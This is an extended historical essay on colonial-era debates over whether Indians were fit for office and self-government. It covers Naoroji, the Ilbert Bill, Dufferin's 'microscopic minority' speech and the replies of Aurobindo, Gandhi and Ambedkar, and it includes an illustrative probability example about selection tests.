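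He also shows how much Indians differ among themselves. Gujarati-speaking Hindus ran a huge foreign trade, while Marathi-speaking Hindus nearby had little to do with commerce. In the Konkan, on the west coast, Hindus and Muslims looked alike, spoke the same language and came from the same stock. Yet Hindus were crowding into the English schools, while barely half a dozen Muslims attended. Naoroji says that if this went on long enough, Crawfurd would have to count them as two races under his theory.

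This argument is related to the group-heterogeneity objection, but that objection relies on competent individuals as examples, and Naoroji seldom argues from individuals. He points to whole communities to show that habits follow history and opportunity more closely than descent. His central claim is that Indians are "not below the average of the head and heart of any other nation". He says Parsis and Hindus have their "fair share of black sheep".

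Naoroji was sensible to argue about averages, because Crawfurd could have admitted that many Indians were brilliant and still maintained that most were inferior. Crawfurd had already exempted the Parsis. Naoroji, a Parsi himself, could have accepted the compliment, but he spent much of his time defending Hindus.

With this approach, Naoroji also concedes the only point Mill's argument depends on, that the English are ahead for now. He says that Indians do not lack capacity, and he asks for a careful study of circumstances before anyone attributes a difference between nations to nature. But Mill also thought that backwardness came from how people lived together, and that good government could cure it. A believer in benevolent despotism would have found little to dispute in some of Naoroji's other statements. He told his audience that England could raise India to its own "political and enlightened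 condition". In an 1867 lecture to the East India Association, which campaigned in London on Indian questions, he blamed India's earlier rulers for "utter incompetence to understand their duties towards their subjects".

Crawfurd himself had sometimes reasoned much as Naoroji did. Wong notes that Crawfurd, in his *History of the Indian Archipelago* (1820), denied that the islanders were lazy by nature. He wrote that they had no reason to work hard because no law protected what they earned. That argument is not specific to islanders, and Naoroji was asking for the same allowance for India.

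Naoroji counted centuries of foreign rule among the causes of Indians' decline, so it was strange for him to defend more foreign rule as the remedy. This difficulty seems to have troubled him less in 1866 than it should have. He avoided it by hoping that British rule, "rightly administered", would be different.

### A career as evidence

Naoroji's life was the kind of evidence he rarely used in his reply. The Madras compilation *The First Indian Member of the Imperial Parliament* (1892) reprints a sketch of his early career. In 1827 a public meeting in Bombay resolved to found professorships in honour of the retiring governor, Mountstuart Elphinstone, and hoped that Indians would one day be qualified to hold them. In its report for 1854–55, the Board of Education announced that it had confirmed Naoroji as professor of mathematics and natural philosophy after he had done the job to its satisfaction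 for nearly two years. He was the first Indian professor in the country.

Like Mill, the founders of the chairs had set a condition of readiness, but an individual could meet theirs without waiting for Indians in general to become good at mathematics.

Luck also played a part in his career. In 1845 Perry offered to pay half the cost of sending Naoroji to England to study law. Wealthy Parsis were to pay the rest, but they withdrew, according to rumour because someone had warned the most prominent of them that the young man might become a Christian. So Naoroji stayed in Bombay and became a professor. Other clever boys had no chief justice interested in them, which is a reason to think that the number of Indians who succeeded was a poor guide to the number who could have.

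After he moved to England in 1855, Naoroji worked to keep tests that judged people individually open to other Indians. In 1859, according to Patel, he took up the case of Rustamji Wadia, a candidate for the Indian civil service whom a sudden change in the age limit had disqualified. In 1865 he and the London Indian Society persuaded the government to restore the marks it had cut for Sanskrit and Arabic in the civil service examination. Mill had praised competitive examination as the way to fill these posts, but whoever sets an examination can exclude a whole people without mentioning them, by lowering an age limit or cutting the marks for the subjects they know best.

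In 1874 Naoroji became chief minister of Baroda, a princely state under British supervision. The appointment could have tested the collective claim, because a successful Indian administration there would have been stronger evidence about Indian self-government than any number of degrees. But his tenure was short. The next year Sir Bartle Frere, a former governor of Bombay, wrote to Naoroji regretting that he had not had the chance to carry out his reforms, which would have been "one of the most interesting experiments possible in a Native State".

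### Holborn and Finsbury

In 1886 Naoroji stood for Parliament as a Liberal in Holborn, a strongly Conservative part of London. He lost by 1,950 votes to 3,651, though some people had doubted he would get even 500.

Two years later the Conservative prime minister, Lord Salisbury, explained that result in a speech in Edinburgh. As Antoinette Burton (2000) recounts in *Tongues Untied*, he said that the winner had run against "a black man", and he doubted that people had yet overcome their prejudices enough for a British constituency to elect one. Taken literally, this was a judgment on British voters rather than on whether Naoroji would make a good member.

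Salisbury went further when he defended himself at Scarborough that December. He called such candidacies "incongruous and unwise", and said that the House of Commons was too peculiar and delicate a machine for anyone born outside the British Isles to manage. This claim covered almost everyone on earth, and his only support for it was that the House had grown out of the daily life of the British people. His rule made a newcomer who had studied British politics for thirty years less fit for Parliament than any native who had never thought about it.

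Many newspapers defended Naoroji, often by insisting that he was not really black. The *St. James Gazette* called him "as fair as a Spaniard", and the *Leader* said that his speech, dress and manners were those of an English gentleman. Burton argues that this defence depended on separating Indians from Africans and ranking Indians higher. Naoroji's defenders argued that Salisbury had put him in the wrong category, but most did not challenge the low opinion of that category. The *Manchester Guardian* also denied that he was black, but added that a British statesman should avoid insulting remarks about race whatever colour Indians were.

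In July 1892 Naoroji stood in Central Finsbury, London, and won by 2,959 votes to 2,956. A recount raised his majority from three to five. His Conservative opponent had held the seat for six years with a majority of five, so the narrow margin was no fair reason to dismiss the result. One London gossip writer had reported that Naoroji expected no more than 300 votes.

Salisbury had doubted in Edinburgh that any British constituency would elect such a man, and the election proved him wrong. It also showed that at least one Indian could win over English voters and sit in their legislature, which disproves the claim that none could. But it could not show what most Indians were capable of, nor that India could sustain a parliament of its own, since Naoroji had joined one that Britain already had.

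### How opponents discounted him

Naoroji's critics mostly avoided calling him incompetent. *The Times* found his election "almost romantic", but said the experiment "cannot in the nature of things be frequently repeated". This was a reasonable forecast, because an Indian who wanted a seat had to move to Britain, find a party willing to adopt him and spend years campaigning. Money, distance and British parties would have kept out most Indians however able they were, so the rarity of Indian members is weak evidence about Indian ability.

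The Spectator argued differently on 9 July 1892. It conceded that the Parsis were "perhaps the most advanced people in Asia" but said that they numbered only eighty-nine thousand and had no connection to Hindus by race, creed or custom. It said a Parsi no more represented Indians than a Nestorian Christian would represent the Ottomans. It added that nothing was more foreign to Hindu and Muslim minds than English Radicalism, which Naoroji professed.

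The magazine confused two meanings of "represent". Naoroji was certainly not a typical Indian, but members of Parliament are rarely typical of anybody, and few people in Finsbury can have resembled their previous member, a landlord. In a passage Burton quotes, Salisbury had called it "purely fictitious" to suppose that one man's mind could reflect those of fifty thousand fellow citizens. Whether Naoroji had any authority to speak for India is a separate and more serious question. The viceroy, Lord Dufferin, had already raised it about educated Indians in general, but it has no bearing on whether Naoroji was competent.

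*St. Stephen's Review*, a Conservative weekly, conceded that Naoroji's election was "not quite so ridiculous" as sending a "Bengali Baboo" to Parliament. *Baboo* was by then a sneer at English-educated Bengalis. On this view, Naoroji was an exception because Parsis were advanced, and a Bengali would have been ridiculous even with a degree.

In 1866 Naoroji had protested that Europeans treated an Indian's misconduct as a fact about all Indians. These reactions complete the pattern, because when an Indian succeeded, his critics treated the success as a fact about him, or about Parsis. Anyone who reasons this way can never learn that he was wrong about Indians, since he counts only their failures. *Amrita Bazar Patrika*, an Indian newspaper, evidently knew this. No English paper would have worried that a bad member for Finsbury might humiliate England, but *Amrita Bazar Patrika* was relieved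 that Finsbury had chosen a man who would not "bring shame or humiliation upon his country".

It is reasonable to discount an exception when asking how many Indians could read in 1892, since one professor barely affects the answer. But when the exception is the person applying for a post, discounting him is wrong, because the rule excludes him and his ability is what matters. A critic who keeps finding exceptions should be able to say how many would change his mind. By the 1860s, hundreds of Indians were already applying for degrees.

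Naoroji's supporters could overstate their case too. *The Hindu* called his election proof of "real constitutional equality", but he represented a London constituency, and India itself had no seats in Parliament. The historian A. R. Venkatachalapathy, reviewing Dinyar Patel's biography *Naoroji* (2020) for The Wire, writes that other members met Naoroji's demands for India with indifference and that his efforts brought few concrete results. Naoroji pressed for civil service examinations to be held in India as well as in Britain, so that candidates would not have to travel overseas. He lost his seat in 1895. According to the review, Patel also criticises Naoroji's silence on caste, untouchability and the representation of minorities. Naoroji had reminded Crawfurd how much Indians differed, but he said less about what those differences would mean if Indians governed themselves.

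Over the years Naoroji relied less on proving that Indians were capable. From the late 1860s he developed what became known as the drain theory, which held that British rule was making India poor, particularly because Indian taxpayers paid the salaries of British officials who took their money home. Speaking in a London suburb in 1900, he asked his audience to imagine that Frenchmen ruled England and carried off ten or twenty million pounds of every hundred million they raised in taxes. This argument answers paternalism without having to show that Indians were capable, since a guardian who is ruining his ward cannot defend himself by proving that the ward is a child. In 1906 Naoroji called publicly for self-government, though still within the empire.

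## The Ilbert Bill of 1883: qualified Indian judges and European defendants

By the early 1880s about thirty Indians belonged to the senior civil service of British India. Some had entered through the examinations that Naoroji campaigned to keep open to Indians. In 1883 the government proposed to let the most senior Indian officials in the service try Europeans for crimes anywhere in British India, and Europeans there protested for most of the year.

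Defenders of the existing ban on such trials wanted to protect European defendants, so the ban was not paternalism towards Indian judges. But many of them also said that Indians were unfit to judge Europeans, even though the government had already tested the judges in question one by one. The dispute was therefore partly about whether a judgment about a people should still be applied to one of its members despite good evidence about that person.

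### Entry by examination

These men belonged to the covenanted civil service, named for the covenant, or contract, that its members signed. Parliament opened it to competition in 1853. Candidates sat written exams in London. Those who passed studied Indian law and languages in England on probation and took further exams before they sailed. In India they worked for years as junior magistrates before they could take charge of a district, which in Bengal held about a million and a half people.

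Indian candidates sat the same exams as English ones, but they had to pay for the voyage and compete in a foreign language. David Carmichael, a member of the Madras government, wrote that an Indian who passed had "won his position by honourable competition with young English gentlemen". He added that civil servants welcomed their Indian colleague and proposed him for the club, but other Europeans there blackballed him.

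From 1879 the viceroy could also appoint Indians who had not sat the London examination. According to the *Abstract of the Proceedings* of the Council of the Governor General of India for 4 January 1884, the service had four Indian members in 1872, three of them new recruits. By the time of the debate it had 33.

### Gupta's promotion

Until 1872, anyone who wanted to prosecute a European in the countryside for a serious offence had to go to a High Court, which might be a thousand miles away. That year a new code of criminal procedure let local magistrates and judges try Europeans if they were themselves European British subjects. As a minister explained in Hansard, a magistrate could imprison a European for up to three months and a sessions judge, who heard graver cases, for up to a year. Barrow Ellis, a member of the viceroy's council, objected at the time that the racial condition would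 cast a stigma "on the whole educated Native population of India". The Council of the Governor General of India heard his objection again in 1883.

The condition did not apply in Calcutta, Madras or Bombay, and Behari Lal Gupta was a magistrate in Calcutta. In a question to a minister recorded in Hansard, an Irish member of Parliament described Gupta as a barrister with eleven years in the service. In 1882 Gupta pointed out to the Bengal government that if it promoted him to run a district, he would lose the power to try Europeans.

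The Government of India called this anomalous in a circular to the provinces that April. An Indian in charge of a district could not take up cases that "his European Assistants may try". Gupta could decide such cases as a magistrate in Calcutta, but he would have lost that power if he had moved to a district, even though his ability was the same.

Most provincial governments agreed that the ban should end, at least for senior men. The chief commissioner of Assam thought such a small step would meet no serious opposition. Carmichael, who opposed it, correctly predicted a British outcry.

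### The bill and the settlement

Courtney Ilbert, the law member of the viceroy's council, introduced the bill in February 1883. He wanted to remove "every judicial disqualification which is based merely on race distinctions". The bill would allow all district magistrates and sessions judges to try Europeans. Provincial governments could give the same power to other officials of certain ranks whom they thought fit.

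Planters, merchants and newspapers attacked the bill, and Europeans founded a defence association to fight it. According to Machona's *Constitutional Panic in British India* (2025), every Calcutta High Court judge objected except Romesh Chunder Mitter, the only Indian among them.

The government first dropped the provision that let provinces choose additional officials. In December Griffith Evans, a member of the council who opposed the bill, proposed letting any European brought before an Indian magistrate demand a European one. Lord Ripon, the viceroy, refused, because defendants could then reimpose the disqualification whenever they liked. The two sides eventually agreed that a European brought before a district magistrate or sessions judge could claim a jury, at least half of it European or American. Machona describes this right as applying only before an Indian judge, but the terms Ripon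 read out covered European judges too. The terms also doubled the maximum prison sentence a district magistrate could give a European, to six months. The council passed the bill in this form early in 1884.

Very few Indian judges stood to gain from the bill. The *Abstract of the Proceedings* of the Council of the Governor General of India for 7 January records that the lieutenant-governor of Bengal had 45 or 48 districts to fill and perhaps two Indians to place in them. District magistrates tried only about 0.7% of the province's criminal cases. He also promised to post an Indian only where a European subordinate could take the cases against Europeans, and he expected the new law to have no practical effect in Bengal. Junior Indian magistrates, who might have received such cases, remained barred from trying them.

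Kristodas Pal, an Indian member of the council, complained that the government had made the two groups of magistrates equal by taking power from the Europeans. European district magistrates had been able to try Europeans without a jury, and now neither they nor their Indian colleagues could do so if the defendant objected. In many districts an Indian defendant still had no right to a jury. In a jury trial, jurors who had passed no examination would decide the facts instead of a judge who had passed several. Pal also feared that jurors drawn from a small, close-knit European settlement would acquit their neighbours.

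### Claims about competence

In May 1882 William Duthoit, a senior judge in northern India, set out two arguments for the ban. One was that Europeans were the dominant race and entitled to have their feelings and prestige considered. The other was that race prejudice might influence Indian judges. He thought the time had come to dismiss the first as mere sentiment.

Duthoit took the second argument seriously, but only about some of the men. He thought those who had competed in England had overcome the prejudices they grew up with and were likely to be as impartial as Europeans. He trusted the viceroy's nominees less, and would have let them try Europeans only after they had shown strength of character and judicial ability. He expected them usually to favour Europeans, not to persecute them. His position is consistent, because the nominees had given less evidence of their fitness to judge.

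The Calcutta judges did not distinguish between candidates in this way. They wrote that Indians, "speaking generally", offered less assurance of impartiality and independence because their nationality and social ties exposed them to outside influence. They insisted that this was no insult to any Indian judge's integrity or ability. But a general tendency is a poor reason to bar a judge whose superiors have watched his conduct for ten years.

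James Fitzjames Stephen, the jurist who had steered the 1872 code through the council, argued similarly in a letter to *The Times*. He wrote that Indians knew nothing of the character of lower-class Englishmen, and that "few know our language well enough to administer justice in it". That may have been true of Indians in general, but the men who had competed in London had passed examinations in English and lived in England. They may have known few English railwaymen or sailors, but the same may have been true of a young magistrate from an English public school.

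Stephen saw that an Indian before an English judge might have the same complaint, but he replied that English judges took the trouble to learn the languages and character of the people. By that reasoning, it is hard to see why years in England could not qualify an Indian to judge the English.

*The Times* made a better argument about the judge's surroundings. It said that an Indian magistrate in Calcutta worked beside European colleagues, in front of an experienced bar and a critical press, but in a remote district he would sit alone, among neighbours who might resent the local planter and could bribe witnesses. An isolated English magistrate would also have no bar or press to watch him, though, and he might dine with the planter. The remedy is better supervision of both. The government adopted one such measure, which the chief justice of Madras had proposed. The High Court could transfer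 a case whenever justice required it, and the trial would stop while someone applied for the transfer.

Some opponents argued instead that Europeans would not trust Indian judges, whatever the judges' abilities. At least one Indian member of the service, an assistant magistrate named Badshah, agreed that this mattered. He warned that the judges would become targets for ridicule and advised the government to leave a small privilege alone. Lord Hartington, a British minister, replied that the ban gave Indians reason for distrust too, since it allowed Europeans to be tried only by judges who might be biased in their favour.

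Ilbert thought the bill's opponents had committed themselves to more than they realised. Barring even an Indian who ran a district from trying minor cases against Europeans implied that no Indian could be trusted with them, however long his training. Ilbert doubted that many people would be bold enough to defend that claim.

Opponents of the bill could usually offer only a claim about averages, which the East India Company's directors had rejected as a ground for exclusion half a century earlier. In an 1834 despatch, the directors noted that officials kept Indians out of certain posts by presuming that Indians' average qualifications reached only a certain level. Under the Act of 1833, they wrote, "Fitness is henceforth to be the criterion of eligibility."

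### How two tests change the odds

The directors did not explain why someone who knows the average should ignore it. A calculation with invented figures shows how little the average can matter once a person has passed good tests.

Suppose that 5% of one group and 30% of another are fit for a post. Applicants face two stages, such as an examination and a period of supervised work. At each stage, 90% of the fit and 5% of the unfit pass. For both the fit and the unfit, passing the first stage does not change the chance of passing the second. If 10,000 people from each group apply, the results, rounded to whole people, are as follows.

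| Invented example | Group with 5% fit | Group with 30% fit |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 fit, 9,500 unfit | 3,000 fit, 7,000 unfit |
| Pass the first stage | 450 fit, 475 unfit | 2,700 fit, 350 unfit |
| Pass both stages | 405 fit, 24 unfit | 2,430 fit, 18 unfit |
| Chance that someone who passed both is fit | about 94% | about 99% |

A fit person is 18 times as likely as an unfit one to pass each stage (90% versus 5%), so each pass multiplies the odds of fitness by 18, and two passes multiply them by 324. In the first group the odds begin at 1 to 19 and end at about 17 to 1. In the second they begin at 3 to 7 and end at about 139 to 1.

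Before the tests, someone from the second group was six times as likely to be fit as someone from the first, but almost everyone who passed is fit, whichever group they come from. An examiner who still rejected everyone from the first group who passed would turn away 405 fit people to avoid 24 unfit ones.

Group membership is still informative, though. Among those who passed, about 5.5% of the first group and 0.7% of the second are unfit, so the risk of a mistake is still roughly eight times as high for the first group. An employer might reasonably care about that if a single mistake would be a disaster. But a third independent stage of the same quality would cut the first group's figure to about 0.3%, lower than the second group's after two stages. The employer therefore has a reason to test again, which is roughly what Duthoit wanted for the nominees.

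### When the group would still matter

The calculation depends on both stages being real tests, and the lieutenant-governor of Bengal denied that the second was one. Ilbert had argued that the rank of district magistrate showed a man's fitness. The lieutenant-governor replied that men in Bengal reached it by seniority. In thirty years he had known the government to refuse it to only one man, an officer who had never fully recovered from sunstroke. If the second stage in the example passed everyone, the two groups' chances of fitness would be 49% and 89%, and a man's group would matter a good deal.

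This was probably the best factual objection to Ilbert's argument. It may not have applied everywhere, since Alfred Lyall, who governed the North-Western Provinces, said that nobody there got a district until experience had shown him fit. Ripon answered that fitness ought to override seniority, which was sensible but did not show that it did in practice. In any case, the objection applied equally to Englishmen promoted by seniority, and nobody proposed to stop them from trying Europeans.

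The group would also matter if the tests shared a weakness. A candidate whom a crammer had drilled for the first examination might pass the next the same way, so the second pass would add little evidence.

The examinations might also have missed the quality that mattered, since a mathematics paper does not show whether a judge will be fair between a planter and a labourer. If nearly all Indians had been biased against Europeans in a way that neither examinations nor ordinary work revealed, even the most brilliant candidate would have remained suspect. The Calcutta judges seem to have believed something like this. By 1883 the belief could be checked, because Indian judges had been hearing civil suits against Europeans for decades, and Indian magistrates in Calcutta had tried Europeans for crimes. In the January debates neither Evans nor his ally Henry Thomas named a European whom one of these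 magistrates had wrongly convicted.

Thomas did describe one appalling decision, in which an Indian judge of the required rank gave three months' imprisonment to a man who had killed a child to fulfil a vow to a goddess. The High Court annulled the sentence and sent an English judge to hold a new trial. Thomas said he was not condemning all Indian judges, only arguing that Ilbert's test was open to reasonable objection. He was right about that, since any selection procedure lets some unfit people through. But the example is little evidence about Gupta, and Thomas did not ask how often English judges had passed absurd sentences.

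Finally, the starting share could be too low for even good tests to make up for it. If only one applicant in 10,000 were fit, someone who passed both stages would have only about a 3% chance of being fit. Anyone who believed this of Indians should have expected nearly all the Indian civil servants to fail at their work, and by 1883 their superiors could see that they had not. Auckland Colvin, a member of the council, said he knew twenty Indian country gentlemen, none of them judges, who were as competent to try these cases as Ilbert himself.

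### Privilege and conquest

Evans argued that the law gave European defendants the privilege of choosing a European judge, and that Ilbert was wrong to describe it as disqualifying Indian judges. He compared the privilege to an English lord's right to be tried by other lords, which nobody thought insulted ordinary judges. He also said that anyone who wanted to abolish a privilege had to justify doing so. Stephen had argued similarly in 1872 that since Hindus and Muslims kept their own personal laws, the English could fairly keep theirs.

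This argument does not depend on Indian judges being incompetent, so evidence of their ability could not refute it, but it has weaknesses. Ilbert pointed out that the government applied Muslim law to Muslims in matters such as marriage and inheritance, but had never promised them Muslim judges. Englishmen in Ceylon already appeared before local magistrates. Ripon, who was a lord, said that if he committed a felony he would certainly not ask the House of Lords to try him. The settlement also fits poorly with an appeal to the ancient rights of Englishmen, because it let Americans count towards the European half of the jury.

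Stephen's case in his letter of 1883 rested on the claim that the government of India was "essentially an absolute Government, founded, not on consent, but on conquest". He thought that the rulers had to remain separate from the people they ruled, and that skin colour was the plainest mark of the difference. This argument did not depend on Indians being incompetent, so it applied however many examinations an Indian had passed. But anyone who makes it gives up Mill's defence of empire, that foreign rule prepares a people to govern themselves.

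Colvin answered that it was too late for such an argument. The government could once have told Indians that it would always keep them in a subordinate position, he said, but it had encouraged them to qualify for higher posts, and they had taken it at its word.

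## Lord Dufferin's "microscopic minority" and who speaks for a people

Lord Dufferin succeeded Ripon as viceroy. On 30 November 1888, shortly before he left India, he told guests at the St Andrew's dinner in Calcutta that the educated Indians asking for a share of power were a "microscopic minority" and did not represent the country. He did not deny that some Indians were highly capable.

Dufferin's target was the Indian National Congress, which had met every December since 1885 to press the government for reforms. Most of its leaders came from the English-educated class, which had also worried his predecessor, Lord Ripon. In 1884 Ripon warned that few Indian questions mattered more than how to deal with the "growing body of Natives educated by ourselves" (quoted in Martin, 1967, *Lord Dufferin and the Indian National Congress, 1885–1888*).

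In his speech, Dufferin answered the group-heterogeneity objection better than most of the Ilbert Bill's opponents had. He accepted that some Indians were competent, but asked why their competence should give them power over everyone else.

### The speech

Dufferin put the population of India at 250 million, of whom about 200 million lived under direct British rule. He said that they spoke 106 languages and that every stage of civilisation existed among them, from the "naked savage hillman" to the "Europeanized native gentleman" with his Western philosophy. He thought this variety was itself a reason for Indians to have a ruler from outside, who could stop one race, class or religion from dominating another.

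He then gave figures for education.

| Dufferin's figures for British India | Number | Share of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Could read and write | at most 10 to 12 million | 5 to 6% |
| Knew any English | under 2 million | under 1% |
| Had left school with good English in the past 25 years | about 500,000 | about 0.25% |
| Had graduated from a university since 1857 | under 8,000 | under 0.004% |

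From these Dufferin concluded that only "a very few thousands" had enough education to take an intelligent view of the questions before the government. He asked how any reasonable man could expect the British to let so few people control the administration of an empire for which Britain was responsible.

Dufferin also objected on constitutional grounds. The councils he thought Congress wanted could block laws and spending, but their members would never have to take over the government they had obstructed. This was a sensible worry, but it had nothing to do with how many Indians could read, and making ministers answerable to the council could also have addressed it.

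Dufferin was willing to let educated Indians into government. He cited with approval a commission's proposal to open more than a hundred senior posts to them, and he had sent London his own suggestions for making more use of Indian advice. His position was more coherent than Mill's, because he would give posts to individuals and objected mainly to letting a small class make decisions that applied to all 200 million people at once, such as those on tax and legislation.

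### How small the minority was

The size of the minority depended on how much education Dufferin required. About one person in 25,000 was a graduate, while about one in 18 could read. His totals also included babies, who have no political say in any country. He counted only schooling, so his 190 million "steeped in ignorance" would include a village headman who had settled disputes for thirty years but couldn't read. Few British voters had been to university either, but people didn't consider the House of Commons unrepresentative for that reason.

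Still, a looser standard of fitness would not have fully justified Congress's claim to speak for India. Even if ten million Indians were fit to judge public questions, that would not show that the other 190 million had chosen them to do so.

Congress was also asking for less than Dufferin implied when he spoke of councils that would bring the British executive "into subjection". That December, The Spectator reported that the plan before the Congress at Allahabad would enlarge the legislative council to thirty members, half elected and half nominated, and leave the viceroy his veto. The magazine admitted that many Englishmen would find this moderate, but it thought that letting the council make all laws and control spending would change the basic principle of Indian government.

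Congress leaders soon treated the phrase as a joke. In an extract from his 1890 presidential address published by the Indian National Congress, Pherozeshah Mehta, a Bombay barrister, said they had survived the charge of being a microscopic minority and also "the atrocious crime of being educated".

### The impartial outsider

The obvious reply to Dufferin was that if small numbers disqualified people from speaking for India, they disqualified the British even more. The senior civil service had about a thousand members, fewer than the graduates he considered scarce. Nearly all of these officials were foreigners, and they answered to a parliament that nobody in India could vote for.

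Dufferin never said that British officials were representative. He saw merit in their belonging to no Indian community, which he thought let them provide an "external, dispassionate, and immutable authority". This argument requires the officials to be impartial, but Dufferin had already told the same audience that the government must watch over Britain's "enormous commercial interests" in India. These included more than £220 million of guaranteed capital, and he said that investors in tea, jute and indigo had relied on English rule remaining dominant.

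He was sharper about the interests of Congress. Its members had tried to limit the income tax, which fell on the better off. If they had really represented the "voiceless millions", he joked, they would have had instructions to make it ten times higher. This was a fair criticism, and good evidence that educated Indians could mistake their own interests for the country's. But British officials, whose salaries came from Indian taxes, could make the same mistake. Poor voters could in time have removed an elected councillor who protected the rich, but they had no way to remove a viceroy. Dufferin thought British authority was better for being immutable.

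Dufferin regretted that Congress had neglected social questions such as wedding expenses, debt and sanitation. Womesh Chandra Bonnerjee, its first president, claimed that Dufferin had steered its founders away from social reform and towards politics, though Martin calls this story undocumented. Dufferin suggested that Congress members could help the government move people out of overcrowded districts, because "they know the ways and habits of the people" and "they know their needs". Oddly, he credited them with this knowledge but denied that they could say what peasants need from a budget.

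A defender could rightly answer that knowing what people need is different from having the authority to speak for them, and this is the best part of Dufferin's case. But people usually get that authority by winning an election, and he held that in the present state of India there could be no "real or effective representation." He was using the lack of a mandate as a reason to refuse the elections that could have supplied one.

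Others also claimed to speak for parts of India. Hansard records that on 6 December a member of Parliament asked whether most of the Indian princes and the leaders of India's Muslims had complained to the government about Congress publications. Muslims had reason to worry about being outvoted, since by Dufferin's count Hindus outnumbered them almost four to one. But no public had elected the princes either, and Dufferin did not call them a microscopic minority.

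### The trouble with being "advanced"

Congress leaders could easily argue for including people like themselves, who had passed the examinations and read the books. But the more they stressed their education, the wider they made the gap between themselves and other Indians, and Dufferin's argument depended on that gap.

Sultan (2020), in *Waiting for the People*, finds that most Indian liberals of the time accepted that the masses were backward. They blamed British rule for this, and argued that the country would develop faster if educated Indians had a share in running it. They took self-government to mean that the "advanced" sections of the people would take part in governing. In 1895 Surendranath Banerjea, one of the most prominent Congress leaders, said that no responsible Congressman had ever asked for representative institutions for the masses.

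This was a shrewd answer to a government that feared democracy, but Sultan thinks it had a serious drawback. If Indians were not yet a people who could authorise a government, only the British people could, so Congress leaders had to appeal to British voters. Naoroji's campaigns for a seat at Westminster fitted this strategy.

The economist and former civil servant Romesh Chunder Dutt made similar use of Mill, quoting his remark that however sincerely others mean to protect people's interests, it is never "safe or salutary to tie up their own hands". Dutt meant that well-intentioned British officials could not look after Indians who had no voice. As Sultan notes, he did not mention that Mill had made an exception of India. The remark also counts against Dutt's own class, because unless peasants can remove a Calcutta barrister who sincerely wishes to protect them, he is no safer for them than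 a sincere viceroy.

An earlier Indian reformer, the Bengali scholar Rammohun Roy, had conceded less. When he visited England in the early 1830s, a parliamentary committee questioned him about the character of Indians. He complained that Europeans generalised too freely, and he described villagers, townspeople and the professional classes separately. He thought the villagers as moral as people anywhere, but was less complimentary about the other two groups. When the committee asked whether Indians could improve, he said they had "the same capability of improvement as any other civilized people". In Sultan's view, nobody said this again as forcefully for the rest of the century.

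Patel (2024), in *A People Made for Democracy*, a review of the book that grew out of Sultan's dissertation, doubts that the early nationalists thought so little of the masses. Bonnerjee had praised the intelligence of the Indian people in 1867. Allan Octavian Hume, a retired British official who helped found Congress, brought peasant cultivators into it and liked to boast that its electorate was larger than Parliament's. Patel finds that in private letters, Hume, Naoroji and others complained about their fellow politicians more often than about the masses. The nationalists also had to be careful in print, where a slip could lead to an accusation of sedition.

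Patel's letters are probably the better guide to what these men believed. But Dufferin was answering their public arguments, in which they had often asked for power because they were unlike most Indians.

### Lawyers without a client

The fiercest Indian criticism of this attitude came from Aurobindo Ghose in *New Lamps for Old*, a series of newspaper articles from 1893. He was twenty-one and had just come home after most of his childhood in England. He wrote that Congress had never made an honest attempt to be a "popular body" and had condemned itself to insignificance by staying within the middle class.

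He quotes the barrister Manmohan Ghose, who argued that the thinking classes had led the unthinking in every age and country, and that educated Indians must therefore "think for those who are still too ignorant" to think for themselves. This is paternalism by Indians towards other Indians, and Dufferin could have made the same argument for the British.

Aurobindo says that Mehta treated politics as a lawsuit between India and the British in India. In this view, the British sense of justice was the judge and Congress leaders were the lawyers, so India, as the client, would be rash to insist on arguing its own case. Aurobindo replies that this method may suit a court but is inadequate for a whole people. The comparison is also weak because a client chooses its lawyers and can dismiss them, and the Indian peasantry had never chosen Mehta.

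Aurobindo disputes the claim that the educated lead in every age and country by citing France, where an "ignorant proletariate" had changed more in five years than respectable Englishmen had in seven centuries. He also cites Ireland, Athens and Rome. These cases refute the claim, but they mostly show that ordinary people can overthrow a government, which is easier than running one, and France had an emperor within fifteen years of the Revolution.

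Aurobindo and Dufferin agreed that Congress did not represent the people of India. Dufferin concluded that Congress should ask for less, but Aurobindo thought it should win the people's support.

### Refusing to wait

In 1906 Naoroji told Congress that it was futile to ask Indians to wait until everyone was ready, since "the British people did not so wait for their parliament". Nobody could become fit for self-government, he said, without practising it. He was right about Britain, which had a parliament for centuries before most of its people could read or vote. But as Sultan points out, he used the same history to argue that a good beginning could be made before the masses had votes. This would have let the educated start governing while everyone else kept waiting, so it did not answer Dufferin's complaint.

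Bal Gangadhar Tilak, a leader of the more radical wing of Congress, compared a nation to a boy who grows up and begins to want a say in running the household. He accepted the old metaphor of a people as a minor and disputed only whether the boy was old enough. He left the British emperor in place as an "invisible" government because he thought Indians still needed somebody's help. His ally Bipin Chandra Pal wanted Indians to train themselves in civic organisations outside the colonial state, but he too thought they had to develop before they could rule. Sultan argues that the radicals, despite their impatience, kept putting off popular sovereignty.

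On his reading, Mohandas Gandhi escaped the difficulty by rejecting the test. In *Hind Swaraj* (1909), Gandhi defined *swaraj*, or self-rule, as learning to rule ourselves, and said that each person had to experience it for himself. He wrote that one drowning man will never save another. Nobody needed to wait for the majority, or for schools and factories. An illiterate weaver who had mastered her fear was already free in the sense that mattered. In 1920 Gandhi promised swaraj within a year if Indians properly adopted his programme of non-cooperation with the government, and people laughed at him.

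Gandhi's idea of swaraj avoids judging whole groups, because no one's freedom depends any longer on the group's average. Its standard, self-control, is at least as hard to meet as literacy, but each person applies it to herself, and a viceroy cannot use it to refuse her anything. The drawback is that Gandhi had partly changed the question, since somebody still has to set the land tax however well people govern themselves. Sultan accepts that this idea of swaraj was hard to turn into institutions.

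Patel objects that Sultan relies too heavily on one early book by Gandhi, who often changed his mind. After Gandhi returned to India, he did appeal to the Indian people, and he had to say what would happen to minorities once Indians governed themselves.

### Ambedkar and the rule of one class by another

At a conference in London in 1931, Gandhi claimed that he himself represented India's untouchables, the people whom caste Hindus treated as polluting. B. R. Ambedkar, also at the conference, denied it. He had been born an untouchable and held doctorates from Columbia and London, and he wanted untouchables to elect their own representatives separately. The British agreed in 1932, but Gandhi began a fast against the plan, and Ambedkar gave it up in return for more reserved seats, for which other Hindus would also vote.

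In *Annihilation of Caste* (1936), Ambedkar wrote that every Congressman who repeated Mill's doctrine that one country is not fit to rule another must also admit that "one class is not fit to rule another class". He asked caste Hindus whether they were fit for political power when they barred untouchables from schools and public wells.

This is a different kind of fitness from what Dufferin had measured. A man may have two degrees and excellent judgment about tariffs and still be unfit to govern people whose touch he thinks defiles him. On the group-heterogeneity objection, he can rightly complain about a viceroy who treats him as a child, but the objection does not give him authority over his neighbours.

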